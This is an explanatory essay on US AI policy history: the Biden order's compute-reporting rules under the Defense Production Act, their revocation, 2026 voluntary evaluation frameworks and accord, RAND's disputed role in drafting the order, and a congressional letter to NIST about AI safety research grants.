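The Bureau of Industry and Security, which ran the reporting for the Commerce Department, explained its legal reasoning in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It relied on a part of the Act that lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The bureau argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models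 to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know which companies were developing such models so that it could judge whether to encourage more development.

The bureau used the same reasoning to justify asking about safety. An unreliable model could cause fatal accidents if a defence contractor built it into a product, and an insecure one could be disabled or manipulated by an enemy. Adversaries might also use such models to develop weapons, and the government had to prepare industry for that.

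Republican politicians and free-market groups objected that this stretched the Act too far. They argued that Congress wrote the law so that the government could get the goods it needed in an emergency. Trump's pandemic orders dealt with an actual shortage, whereas nobody claimed a shortage of AI in 2023. The Act's definition of "national defense" includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space, but does not obviously cover a general-purpose chatbot made for the public.

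A second objection was that Biden was using a power meant for studying industry to supervise it. The bureau's ordinary surveys cover matters such as employment, supply chains, finances and research spending. A continuing duty to report whether a model can copy itself looks more like safety regulation, and no law gave the Commerce Department that job. On this view, Biden should have asked Congress for such a system.

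The government's best argument was that the Act's text is broad, covering information the president considers "necessary or appropriate" to administer it. That seems enough to defend a single survey asking a few companies what they were building and how they protected it. It is a weaker defence of permanent reporting, particularly on tests that have little to do with supplying the armed forces. While the order was in force, no court ruled on whether the Act authorised the reporting.

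### From the first reports to revocation

Biden had given the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). On 26 January, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. In a fact sheet that month, archived by the American Presidency Project, the White House said the administration had used the Act to "compel" developers to report safety test results.

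The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that AI developers had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the computing clusters they owned. It did not name the companies or describe the results. The Defense Production Act restricts disclosure of such business information, which made it easier for companies to be candid but left outsiders unable to judge whether the reports were useful.

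In September 2024 the bureau proposed replacing the one-off survey with quarterly reports. The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register, would require a company to notify the bureau each quarter of any covered training run or cluster planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing left to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

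The bureau kept the 10²⁶ threshold and left biological models for a separate survey. The rule would also count a common step in AI training, multiplying two numbers and adding a third, as two operations. Without such a convention, two companies could report totals that differed by a factor of two for the same training run.

The bureau proposed raising the networking speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude clusters with slower links. But it also proposed dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so a company probably could not have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between two well-connected buildings.

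The rule also added a fourth category to what companies had to disclose, covering other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. The bureau attributed this category to section 4.2, but the White House text contains only the first three. This open-ended category lends some support to the critics' fear that reporting duties would grow once they existed.

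The burden would nevertheless have been small. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them rich technology firms, and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or some eight weeks of one employee's time. Citing Epoch AI's list of large models, the bureau added that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Most of what companies reported in 2024 must therefore have concerned clusters and future plans. People arguing over the foundation's influence often asked who would bear the cost of stricter rules, but that question had little to do with this reporting rule.

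President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had not finalized the rule and did not continue the reporting scheme. xAI released Grok-3 the following month. It had very probably done most of the training while the order was in force, so the model would have been among the first large systems to which the 10²⁶ threshold applied.

### What the government has agreed with developers in 2026

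Trump's officials had criticised Biden's approach to AI as burdensome, but in 2026 they began arranging to examine new models themselves. By May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some models before deployment. Nusca (2026), in *Trump's AI policies sound oh so familiar*, presented this as a return to Biden-era policies, with more emphasis on immediate national security risks and less on threats to human existence. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that companies would release models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a drug, so he was in effect describing licensing.

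The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, instead set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A draft from May contained the same exclusion but allowed up to 90 days of access, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

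Biden's order was compulsory and Trump's is voluntary, but they also differ in what officials can examine and how models are selected. Biden's officials would have received documents about a model, while Trump's may get to use the model itself. Biden's order applied above a published compute threshold, which any company could check against its own plans. Under Trump's order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Measuring ability directly is less crude than using a compute threshold, but the secrecy is a drawback. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes.

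In August, an official confirmed that the Trump administration had finished its AI framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published it on 10 September.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name uses the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that companies should set up: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory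 requirements, but it could still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign.

In early December the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. The auditors will report to the companies' boards, whereas Biden's order required developers to report safety results to the government.

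MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November. The bill is much closer to licensing than anything in Biden's order. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before releasing them, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. A company could generally release the model only after following the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

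## RAND's part in drafting the order

Nearly seven weeks after Biden signed the order, Politico reported that RAND had helped to write it. Brendan Bordelon's article of 16 December 2023, *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*, linked this work to the money RAND had received from Open Philanthropy earlier that year. His claim was more specific than the one he had made in October about congressional fellows, whom nobody had connected to a particular clause. He now named section 4, which contained the compute reporting provisions, as the part RAND had helped to write.

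### What Politico's report rested on

Bordelon had a recording of an internal RAND meeting in October 2023, an account from an unnamed AI researcher, and comments from RAND's spokesperson.

The best evidence that RAND took part is the recording in which Matheny said, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Senator Cruz, in a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote that he had "openly admitted" this. "Openly" is misleading, because Matheny was speaking at an internal meeting and the public learned of his remarks only after Politico obtained the audio. RAND later confirmed that it had advised on the order, so the evidence does not depend only on Matheny, who might have exaggerated RAND's importance in front of his staff.

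The recording also captured some employees' worry that, by accepting Open Philanthropy's funding, RAND had come to be used to put effective altruism's ideas into policy. Bordelon discussed this worry two days later in an interview with Schreckinger (2023) for the Politico newsletter *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. It doesn't prove that the money changed a recommendation, but these employees knew RAND's safeguards from the inside and still had doubts.

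The harshest judgement came from the unnamed researcher, who thought RAND had been the "initial recommender" of key parts of the order, which the administration then adopted, rather than just helping the administration draft and implement its own priorities. In the researcher's view, this had turned RAND from a "technical assistance operation" into an "influence operation". Liberty Nation, an opinion site, repeated the remarks.

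According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz thought the spokesperson was trying to minimise RAND's role, but the statement seems to concede what the researcher objected to. That largely depends on whether "initial" means that RAND was the first to suggest a provision or only that its suggestions were preliminary.

The least supported claim is that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts. Cruz took it from Politico and did not say who had told Politico. The claim goes beyond what Matheny and the spokesperson had acknowledged, so it most likely came from the researcher. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) went further, listing "drafting the final documents" as part of RAND's work. Even Cruz, a hostile critic, did not claim that. He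 also asked RAND to explain its role in detail, which suggests that he had not seen any drafts.

### A licensing proposal from spring 2023

Without the drafts, the best available way to judge RAND's part is to compare the order with what its staff had proposed beforehand. In April 2023, Alstott wrote that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff members. An unsigned document, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, may well be that proposal. It refers to a Commerce Department agency's request for comment on AI accountability, which opened that April, as recent.

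The wording also suggests that Alstott wrote the document. It shares 20 consecutive words with his Senate testimony of 19 September 2023, warning that AI could hasten the spread of several kinds of weapon, "progressively more general intelligence, and other threats not yet conceived". Alstott may have written the document or borrowed from a colleague who did. Either way, someone had already worked out RAND's later argument in detail six months before Biden signed the order.

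The authors proposed controls at three stages, which they called AI hardware, AI creation and AI proliferation. Anyone gathering more than about 1,000 specialised AI chips would need a licence and would have to report large training runs on them. Developers would need a second licence to train a model with more than about 10²⁷ "bit operations", and a third to release it. The release conditions would be lighter for a company that only let people use a model through a website, because it could still fix the model later, and stricter for publishing the model's weights, because nobody can recall them.

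They explained that each stage covered gaps in the others. Releasing a model is as easy as uploading a file, so officials need to know about the training beforehand, and they can find it only if they know where the chips are. A developer might still escape notice by splitting the training into smaller runs, which was one reason for checking models again before release. They acknowledged that their scheme could not stop individuals from adapting a published model, which takes little computing power. They compared the likely result to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which is imperfect but limits the spread of weapons.

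Matheny presented the same three-stage idea in public. He testified to the House Science Committee on 22 June 2023, and in August he wrote in the Washington Post that the government should oversee AI hardware, training and deployment. According to GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023), he argued that only a few companies buy advanced chips in large numbers, so a federal regulator could "track and license large concentrations of AI chips". His main example was Meta's LLaMA model, which the company could not remove from the internet after it leaked. RAND promoted the article in a newsletter, *To Regulate AI, Start with the Supply Chain* (2023).

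By September, Alstott was asking for less. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), his written Senate testimony, no longer called for licences by name and applied the hardware rules to clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, about ten times the number in the spring proposal. The order's threshold was up to ten times higher again, equivalent to about 100,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations per second. Faster chips narrow that second gap, but they would have to be ten times as fast to close it.

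The training threshold changed much less. If each calculation uses 16-bit numbers and counts as 16 bit operations, the spring proposal's 10²⁷ bit operations equal about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations, not far below the 10²⁶ in both the testimony and the order. The duty attached to the threshold changed from a licence in the spring proposal to security measures and an independent assessment in Alstott's testimony, and then to a report in the order.

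### Alstott's six recommendations beside section 4

Cruz wrote in his 2024 letter that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony. He supported this with a footnote inviting readers to compare the two documents, but did not compare them himself.

| Alstott's recommendation | Nearest provision in section 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second; the Commerce Department proposes identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Reporting adopted at a higher threshold; no security duty; narrower customer checks |
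| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft and leaks | Developers above 10²⁶ operations report how they protect models | Same number, weaker duty |
| Independent assessors review models before, during and after training, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report the results of their own red-team tests | Mostly rejected |
| Companies and government share safety problems in a legal safe harbour | None | Absent |
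| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines check who their customers are | The White House science office writes a screening framework that includes customer checks; federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that follow it | Partly adopted, through research funding |
| Suppliers screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers screening; the order sets no length | Partly adopted, through research funding |

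Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, which is useful for research but could help someone build a dangerous virus. Alstott wanted the government to require every supplier to check orders and customers. Biden had less direct power over these companies, so he told agencies that fund life-science research to make the checks a condition of their grants. That would reach many customers, but not a supplier that sold only to private buyers.

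Cruz's statement is wrong as written. Section 4 covered the subjects of five recommendations but adopted none in full. It left out the safe harbour, although the Defense Production Act lets a president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protect them from antitrust claims.

Biden's order differed most from Alstott's recommendations on independent assessment. Alstott wanted models tested at regular intervals during training and rigorously reviewed before release, and said that models found insufficiently safe could be held until developers had fixed them. He compared this assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, which the agency can refuse to approve. Biden's order let a company release a model whatever its tests showed. This recommendation gave the most cause for concern to critics who feared that the foundation's grantees would bring about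 licensing, and it is one of the two that the White House left out entirely or almost entirely.

Cruz's claim is much easier to defend if it is limited to the compute reporting provisions and the biological part of section 4.4, where the two texts are most alike. Both used a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations, made large clusters reportable, addressed the theft of models and relied on screening synthetic DNA. They appeared six weeks apart. But section 4 also covered matters that Alstott did not raise, such as labelling AI-generated content and protecting critical infrastructure.

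The short interval also makes the match harder to interpret, because an order of this size takes months to negotiate and much of its text probably existed by 19 September. Alstott may have given the White House these ideas earlier in the year. He may also have known from his contacts there what officials were considering, and recommended to the Senate what he expected the order to contain.

### The legal authority

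The match in legal authority is more telling than the match in numbers. The order cited the Defense Production Act without specifying a section. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded that the order relied mainly on section 705, the Act's information-gathering power. They noted that section 4.2 of the order repeats section 705's language about "information, reports, or records", and that Commerce Secretary Raimondo described the scheme as a survey.

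The spring proposal had identified the same section of the Act, by its US Code citation, as a way to track AI hardware "and perhaps also AI Creation". It reasonably called this a "novel, though credible" use of the power. Bullock and colleagues found that the Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 to survey industries relevant to defence, and had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994. Someone new to the question might not have thought of using it this way.

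But the department's Bureau of Industry and Security knew the section well because it ran those surveys. Once the White House wanted information from companies without waiting for Congress, the bureau's lawyers would probably have suggested the power they already used. The match shows that the idea was available to Alstott or someone near him in the spring, but not that the White House got it from them.

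The law may also explain why the order stopped at reporting. Bullock and colleagues examined a scheme with the same three stages, under almost the same names, and asked whether a president could create it with existing powers. Their short answer was "no". The spring proposal had similarly concluded that section 705 could support tracking but not licensing. For licensing it suggested export controls, the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons data, conditions on federal contracts, or new legislation. The difference between what RAND's leaders wanted and what Biden signed is therefore weak evidence that the White House ignored them, since he could have agreed with them completely and still lacked the power to require licences.

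### Other sources of the same ideas

Several organisations had made similar proposals before Alstott testified. In July, two months earlier, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the government track data centres capable of training the most advanced models, require them to meet minimum cybersecurity standards, and run checks on anyone using large amounts of compute (CNAS, 2023). Alstott's recommendation on clusters was almost the same. The question CNAS was answering had mentioned registration, certification and licensing as possible approaches, so the people who asked it were already considering such measures.

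The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had also invited proposals directly. GovAI, a British research organisation, recommended in its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* that developers report training runs above a threshold. It also called compute a "particularly promising node" for governing advanced AI, wanted companies to meet cybersecurity standards, and thought that licences might become necessary for deployment and perhaps for development.

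These proposals weaken the claim that only RAND could have been the source, but they do little to separate the order from Open Philanthropy, which has funded both organisations. If one foundation funds several groups that give the White House similar advice, officials may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The proposals could still be right, and the groups may have reached them separately, but counting them as three separate sources would overstate the ideas' outside support.

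Companies provide better evidence that RAND was not alone in bringing the idea of licensing to Washington. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said something similar soon afterwards. Microsoft did not depend on foundation grants to form its views on AI policy, though large companies may have had their own reasons for supporting licences that small competitors would struggle to obtain.

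The most likely source for other parts of section 4.2 is the set of voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in July 2023. The companies promised to have both their own staff and outside testers check their models for dangerous abilities, and to protect unreleased weights. Biden's order required developers to report on both. The administration could have written those duties without RAND's help to make its own agreement enforceable, but the commitments do not explain the order's provisions on computing clusters or its 10²⁶ threshold.

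Alstott described 10²⁶ operations as several times more than any previous model had used, which fits Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The figure is not very distinctive, because anyone who wanted a round number that would exempt existing models and cover the next generation would probably have chosen the next power of ten.

White House officials had also been thinking about compute for some time. Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the 2022 limits on chip exports to China, according to the Washington Examiner. Matheny and Alstott had worked on technology and national security in the same White House before they went to RAND. RAND's influence on the administration can barely be separated from the administration's influence on RAND, because a small group of people had developed these ideas together. In 2023, some of them were in government and others had left.

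### RAND's replies

RAND's earliest answer was that funders do not shape its findings, as its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said in October 2023. By December, its position was that Open Philanthropy's money did not influence the substance of its recommendations. According to a footnote in Alstott's testimony, RAND's safeguards are reviewing its research publications for quality, requiring staff to disclose conflicts of interest, screening projects, publishing its findings and disclosing who paid for published research.

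Most of these protections are strongest for published work. According to the same footnote, the testimony "is not a research publication", though witnesses draw on RAND's research. According to another, the opinions are Alstott's own and not those of RAND or its sponsors. The testimony does not mention Open Philanthropy. A private memo or draft for the White House is even less like a research publication, and outsiders cannot check its reasoning or find out who paid for it. RAND's conflict-of-interest rules presumably still applied to the people who wrote it, but the reviews and disclosures that would reassure a sceptic may not have applied.

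In December Hiday also said that RAND's purpose was to research important subjects and then share its "research, analysis and expertise with policymakers", according to DailyAI's summary of Politico's report. This is a good defense of think tanks helping to write policy, but Bordelon had not objected to that. When Schreckinger asked whether think tanks were supposed to be close to government, Bordelon said it was not necessarily uncommon for Matheny and Alstott to have moved straight from the White House to RAND. He objected to their links with effective altruism, which he associated with the leading AI companies, and to the foundation's money, and Hiday's answer addressed neither.

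RAND gave its most specific account of its involvement in response to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* (2025). A spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it.

The "no role" statement is consistent with the recording if it refers only to Matheny himself. On the recording he said that RAND had helped to draft the order, and Politico named Alstott as the senior figure in that work. But the statement omits Matheny's public campaign for the government to track large concentrations of chips. Alstott wrote that his own testimony built on Matheny's. The statement also omits that Open Philanthropy's discretionary gifts gave Matheny control over how RAND used money for work in this field. Even if he wrote none of the order, he may have had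 more influence on RAND's advice than anyone else there.

The statement that researchers answered requests is also hard to reconcile fully with the earlier account of initial recommendations. Both could be true if an official asked RAND how to track large training runs and received a proposal nobody in the White House had considered. But Alstott had also shared a licensing proposal with some 40 congressional staff members that spring, which looks more like advocacy than a response to requests.

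Fox News also quoted a former Defense Department official who accused Matheny of setting out to "infiltrate" think tanks and government with effective altruists. The official pointed to a 2017 speech to an effective altruism forum in which Matheny said there was "low-hanging fruit within government positions that we should be picking as effective altruists". Matheny said even "fairly junior positions" could have great influence, and recommended work for government contractors and think tanks as another route.

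The official's word "infiltrate" suggests secrecy, but Matheny was giving career advice at a conference. RAND's spokesperson said Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service and valued a wide range of views. Still, he had asked his listeners to take these jobs as members of a movement with its own priorities, so RAND employees who worried that their institution was becoming a vehicle for that movement had reasonable grounds to ask. The speech came six years before the order and is not evidence of how the order was drafted.

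The spokesperson added that "existential threat" was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI. Alstott's written testimony partly supports this. He warned about a lone attacker causing a pandemic that killed millions, and about leaked models that nobody could take back, but he did not use the word "existential" or predict human extinction. His priorities still matched those of people who worry about catastrophic risk. None of his six recommendations dealt with privacy, discrimination or jobs, all of which the order addressed elsewhere.

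### What was ordinary and what was not

Officials regularly ask RAND for advice. Alstott testified that it managed four federally funded research and development centres, which are run by outside organisations and exist partly to give agencies expertise they lack. If the White House asked RAND for a paragraph on how to define a large computing cluster, writing one would have been part of RAND's normal work. RAND has offered the Trump administration the same service, telling Fox News that much of its recent analysis concerned parts of the president's AI Action Plan, including AI evaluations, secure data centres and energy.

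RAND's contribution to the order was unusual because it became known only through a leak, after Biden had signed it. GovAI and CNAS had recommended provisions too, and the White House had asked the public for ideas, but anyone could read what those organisations had proposed, and rivals could argue against it. The White House does not have to publish a draft executive order for comment, so the companies that would have to report had no formal chance to see the provisions or learn who had suggested them. The researcher's distinction between a helper and an initial recommender does not identify this problem, since there is nothing wrong with being the first to recommend a good provision.

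It was also unusual that RAND's leaders had already campaigned for the answer they gave. RAND's reputation depends on clients believing that its analysts could have reached a different conclusion. Officials who consulted Alstott in 2023 would have known his opinion, and may have gone to him because they shared it. They got expert advice, but not a neutral assessment of whether reporting was a good idea.

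RAND's public replies leave open who paid for the work. A government sponsor could have funded it under an existing contract, or RAND could have used its own money. RAND could also have used the April 2023 gift from Open Philanthropy, which included a fund for research on behalf of policymakers. A White House request would have fitted that purpose well. The foundation would then have paid for work the government had asked for, without choosing the project or seeing the result. This would be legal and consistent with RAND's statement about its independence. But a private donor with strong opinions on AI would have covered part of the cost of writing federal policy on it, whereas taxpayers covered that cost when Buchanan went to the White House.

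## The House Science Committee's letter to NIST

On 14 December 2023, two days before Politico reported RAND's part in drafting the order, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, about the agency's new AI Safety Institute. NIST is the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The members complained that NIST apparently planned to give public money to two outside groups for AI safety research without letting anyone else apply. Earlier complaints had been about private money that paid for advice to the government.

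The lawmakers did not mention Open Philanthropy, and RAND appears only in a footnote. Their letter became part of the controversy over the foundation later that month, when Politico reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that RAND was one of the two groups.

### How the institute began

NIST launched the institute in November 2023 together with a consortium of outside organisations, according to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Findings Recommendations AI Safety* (2024). Accounts of its origin differ. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's press release about the letter, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), says Biden's order established it. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) traces it to talks at the AI Safety Summit in Britain that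 month. NIST (2024) says only that the institute came after the order. NIST's version is the safest because the order gave the agency many testing and standards tasks but did not mention an AI safety institute.

Congress had not created the institute, so it started without its own budget or grant programme. Yet the order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing safe AI. Politico called the agency "notoriously resource-strapped" and wrote that it would almost certainly need help from outside researchers. Officials therefore had good reason to turn to organisations they already knew, and RAND had just advised the White House on the order.

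### The signatories and their request

Three Republicans and their Democratic counterparts on the committee signed the letter. Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, chaired the committee, and Zoe Lofgren of California was its senior Democrat. Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican, and Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, led its research and technology subcommittee. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, led its investigations and oversight subcommittee. Their joint signatures make the letter hard to dismiss as a partisan attack on Biden's order.

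The letter's signatories applauded NIST's work on AI and recalled that the committee's members had supported it through two laws, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the CHIPS and Science legislation. The committee also knew RAND well, and Matheny had testified before it in June 2023. The hearing transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2023), lists Dewey Murdick, then the executive director of CSET, as another witness. Two of the witnesses the committee chose that day therefore ran organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. The committee also had a Horizon fellow on its staff.

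The six objected that NIST was planning research awards without a public announcement or a competition. They also thought that much AI safety research was poor, and warned NIST to hold anyone it funded to the standards that apply to other federal research. They asked for a briefing on how the institute would make awards and use its money, which was a mild request, since a committee with authority over an agency can demand documents or call its director to a hearing.

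They also told NIST to slow down, writing that designing good tests for successive generations of language models "could itself take years" and that the work should not be "rushed at the expense of doing it right". The criticism applied to the White House as much as to NIST, since Biden had set the deadline.

### Six weeks of silence

The letter itself gives little of the background to the first complaint. Heather Vaughan, a spokeswoman for Lucas, supplied it to Politico:

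- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs the order.
- **2 November:** NIST staff tell committee staff that the agency intends to make research grants on AI safety to two outside groups. Vaughan says there was no apparent competition, public posting or notice of a funding opportunity.
- **17 November:** NIST holds a public listening session on the institute and does not mention the grants.
- **11 December:** NIST briefs congressional staff and again does not mention them.
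- **14 December:** The six members send their letter.

NIST's silence at the listening session is weak evidence that it was hiding anything. An agency has reasons not to discuss possible recipients in public before it has settled its awards, and the session was held to hear from others. The briefing on 11 December is harder to excuse, because committee staff already knew about the two groups and NIST could have said whether the plan had changed without revealing anything new to them.

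The first date is also awkward for NIST, because its staff could hardly have surveyed the field in the three days after Biden signed the order. Someone had probably chosen, or at least suggested, the two groups while the order was still in draft. That would fit Politico's account of RAND's closeness to the White House, but it would equally fit NIST having planned for months and asked the obvious candidates first.

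Vaughan's account comes from one side, but NIST did not deny it. A NIST spokesperson told Politico that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process to support cooperative research opportunities" and that "no determinations have been made". The spokesperson would not say whether NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November that they intended to work with RAND. NIST added that it was maintaining its scientific independence and would carry out its duties under the order openly.

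Both accounts can be true. NIST may have intended in early November to fund two groups directly and then changed its mind, either before the letter arrived or because of it. Or its staff may have described a preliminary idea that the committee took for a decision. Either way, soon after the letter NIST promised to consider the competition the six had asked for.

### Competitive and direct awards

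When a federal agency holds a grant competition, it publishes a notice stating what it wants to fund, how much money it has, who may apply and how it will judge the applications. Reviewers score the proposals against those criteria, and an official chooses among them. Losing applicants at least know what they were competing for, and Congress can check the result against the notice.

In a direct award, the agency chooses the recipient first and then works out the project with it. Agencies do this when they think only one organisation has the necessary expertise or equipment, when there is no time for a competition, or when Congress has named the recipient. The method is legal and often sensible, but nobody outside the agency can test the claim that no one else could do the work.

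A direct award does not have to be secret. NIST's *Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2026), a template for non-competitive awards, requires much the same details as an ordinary notice, including the legal authority for the award, its purpose, the maximum amount and the application deadline. Any organisation outside the federal government is eligible by default, but the office running the programme can narrow eligibility if it has "a rational basis". The template is more than two years newer than the letter, and NIST's practice in 2023 may have been different. Still, it shows that secrecy and lack of competition are separate objections, though the signatories combined them. NIST could have published its plans in November 2023 and still chosen the recipients itself, and other researchers could then have argued with the choice.

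The kind of award also matters. A grant recipient largely does its own work, while under a cooperative agreement the agency takes a substantial part, which according to NIST generally means developing the project together with the recipient. Vaughan spoke of grants, Politico described a partnership, and NIST referred to "cooperative research". If NIST meant a cooperative agreement, the two groups would have helped decide how the government tests AI models, and companies might later have had to pass those tests. That influence would have mattered more than the money to an organisation with strong opinions about AI.

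RAND does not have to compete for each project at its four federally funded research centres. According to its *Contract Vehicles for the U.S. Federal Government*, the centres work under long-term "sole-source" contracts, in which the agency deals with a single supplier. The justification is that neither the agency nor its existing contractors could do the research as effectively. NIST would have had more trouble making that argument about AI evaluation in 2023, when universities, companies and several nonprofits were working on it.

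### The RAND report in the footnotes

The six also complained, more broadly, that findings in AI safety research are "often self-referential" and do not benefit from revision after expert criticism. They added that the field lacks agreement on its scope and definitions, and that its organisations routinely "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* lists evaluation methods that lack validity among the faults the six wanted NIST to avoid. A test is valid if its score measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

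The lawmakers put the evidence for their charges against the whole field in footnotes. One footnote cites a RAND report on AI and biological attacks, which, according to Politico, they listed as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic peer review.

RAND had published the report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, in October 2023. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest described a method for testing whether language models would help someone plan such an attack, and reported preliminary results. The models had not given explicit instructions for making a weapon, but the researchers thought the models' answers could assist with planning. They did not name the models.

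RAND replied that the report had passed its usual quality process, which includes peer review, according to technoartistsnews' *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), a garbled copy of what seems to be a longer version of Politico's story. This does not contradict the footnote, because RAND arranges its own reviews, whereas an academic journal's editors choose the reviewers and can refuse to publish. The footnote is correct if it means review by a journal, but misleading if a reader takes it to mean that no expert had checked the work.

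The footnote supports some of the signatories' charges better than others. RAND withheld the models' names, so nobody else could repeat the tests, which fits the complaint about secrecy. But it is reasonable to keep quiet about a model's weaknesses in this field, and the researchers had presented their results as provisional. One think tank's interim report also cannot show that a whole field routinely behaves this way.

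RAND published the final study on 25 January 2024, six weeks after the letter. The researchers had small teams play groups planning a biological attack. Some teams could use a language model and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks. Experts then rated how viable the plans were, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a model. The models produced some troubling answers, but these generally repeated information already online.

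The study had only about a dozen teams, so it could have missed a modest effect. It acknowledged that it had not measured how far the models were from being useful, and recommended more tests with more models and people. The newest randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), gave 153 novices practical laboratory tasks and found no significant difference in how many completed them all with a language model's help. Nobody has yet published such a trial using the stronger models of 2026.

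The letter's six signers were right to distrust the preliminary result, because the final study's comparison with a control group did not support the worry that result had raised. But RAND made that comparison itself and published the findings, although Matheny and Alstott had both warned Congress about AI and biological weapons. This is evidence against the idea that RAND's researchers produced whatever would help their leaders' case. At least for RAND, it also counts against an AI policy professional's claim to Politico that people worried about existential risk use no benchmarks.

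### The dispute over emergent abilities

Another footnote concerns "emergent" abilities, which smaller language models appear to lack and larger ones appear to acquire suddenly. If dangerous abilities can appear without warning, an institute that tests AI cannot rely on tests of today's models to predict what the next generation will do, and officials have a stronger reason to inspect every large model before its release.

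In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues reported that on tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored at about chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharpness often came from the way researchers scored the answers.

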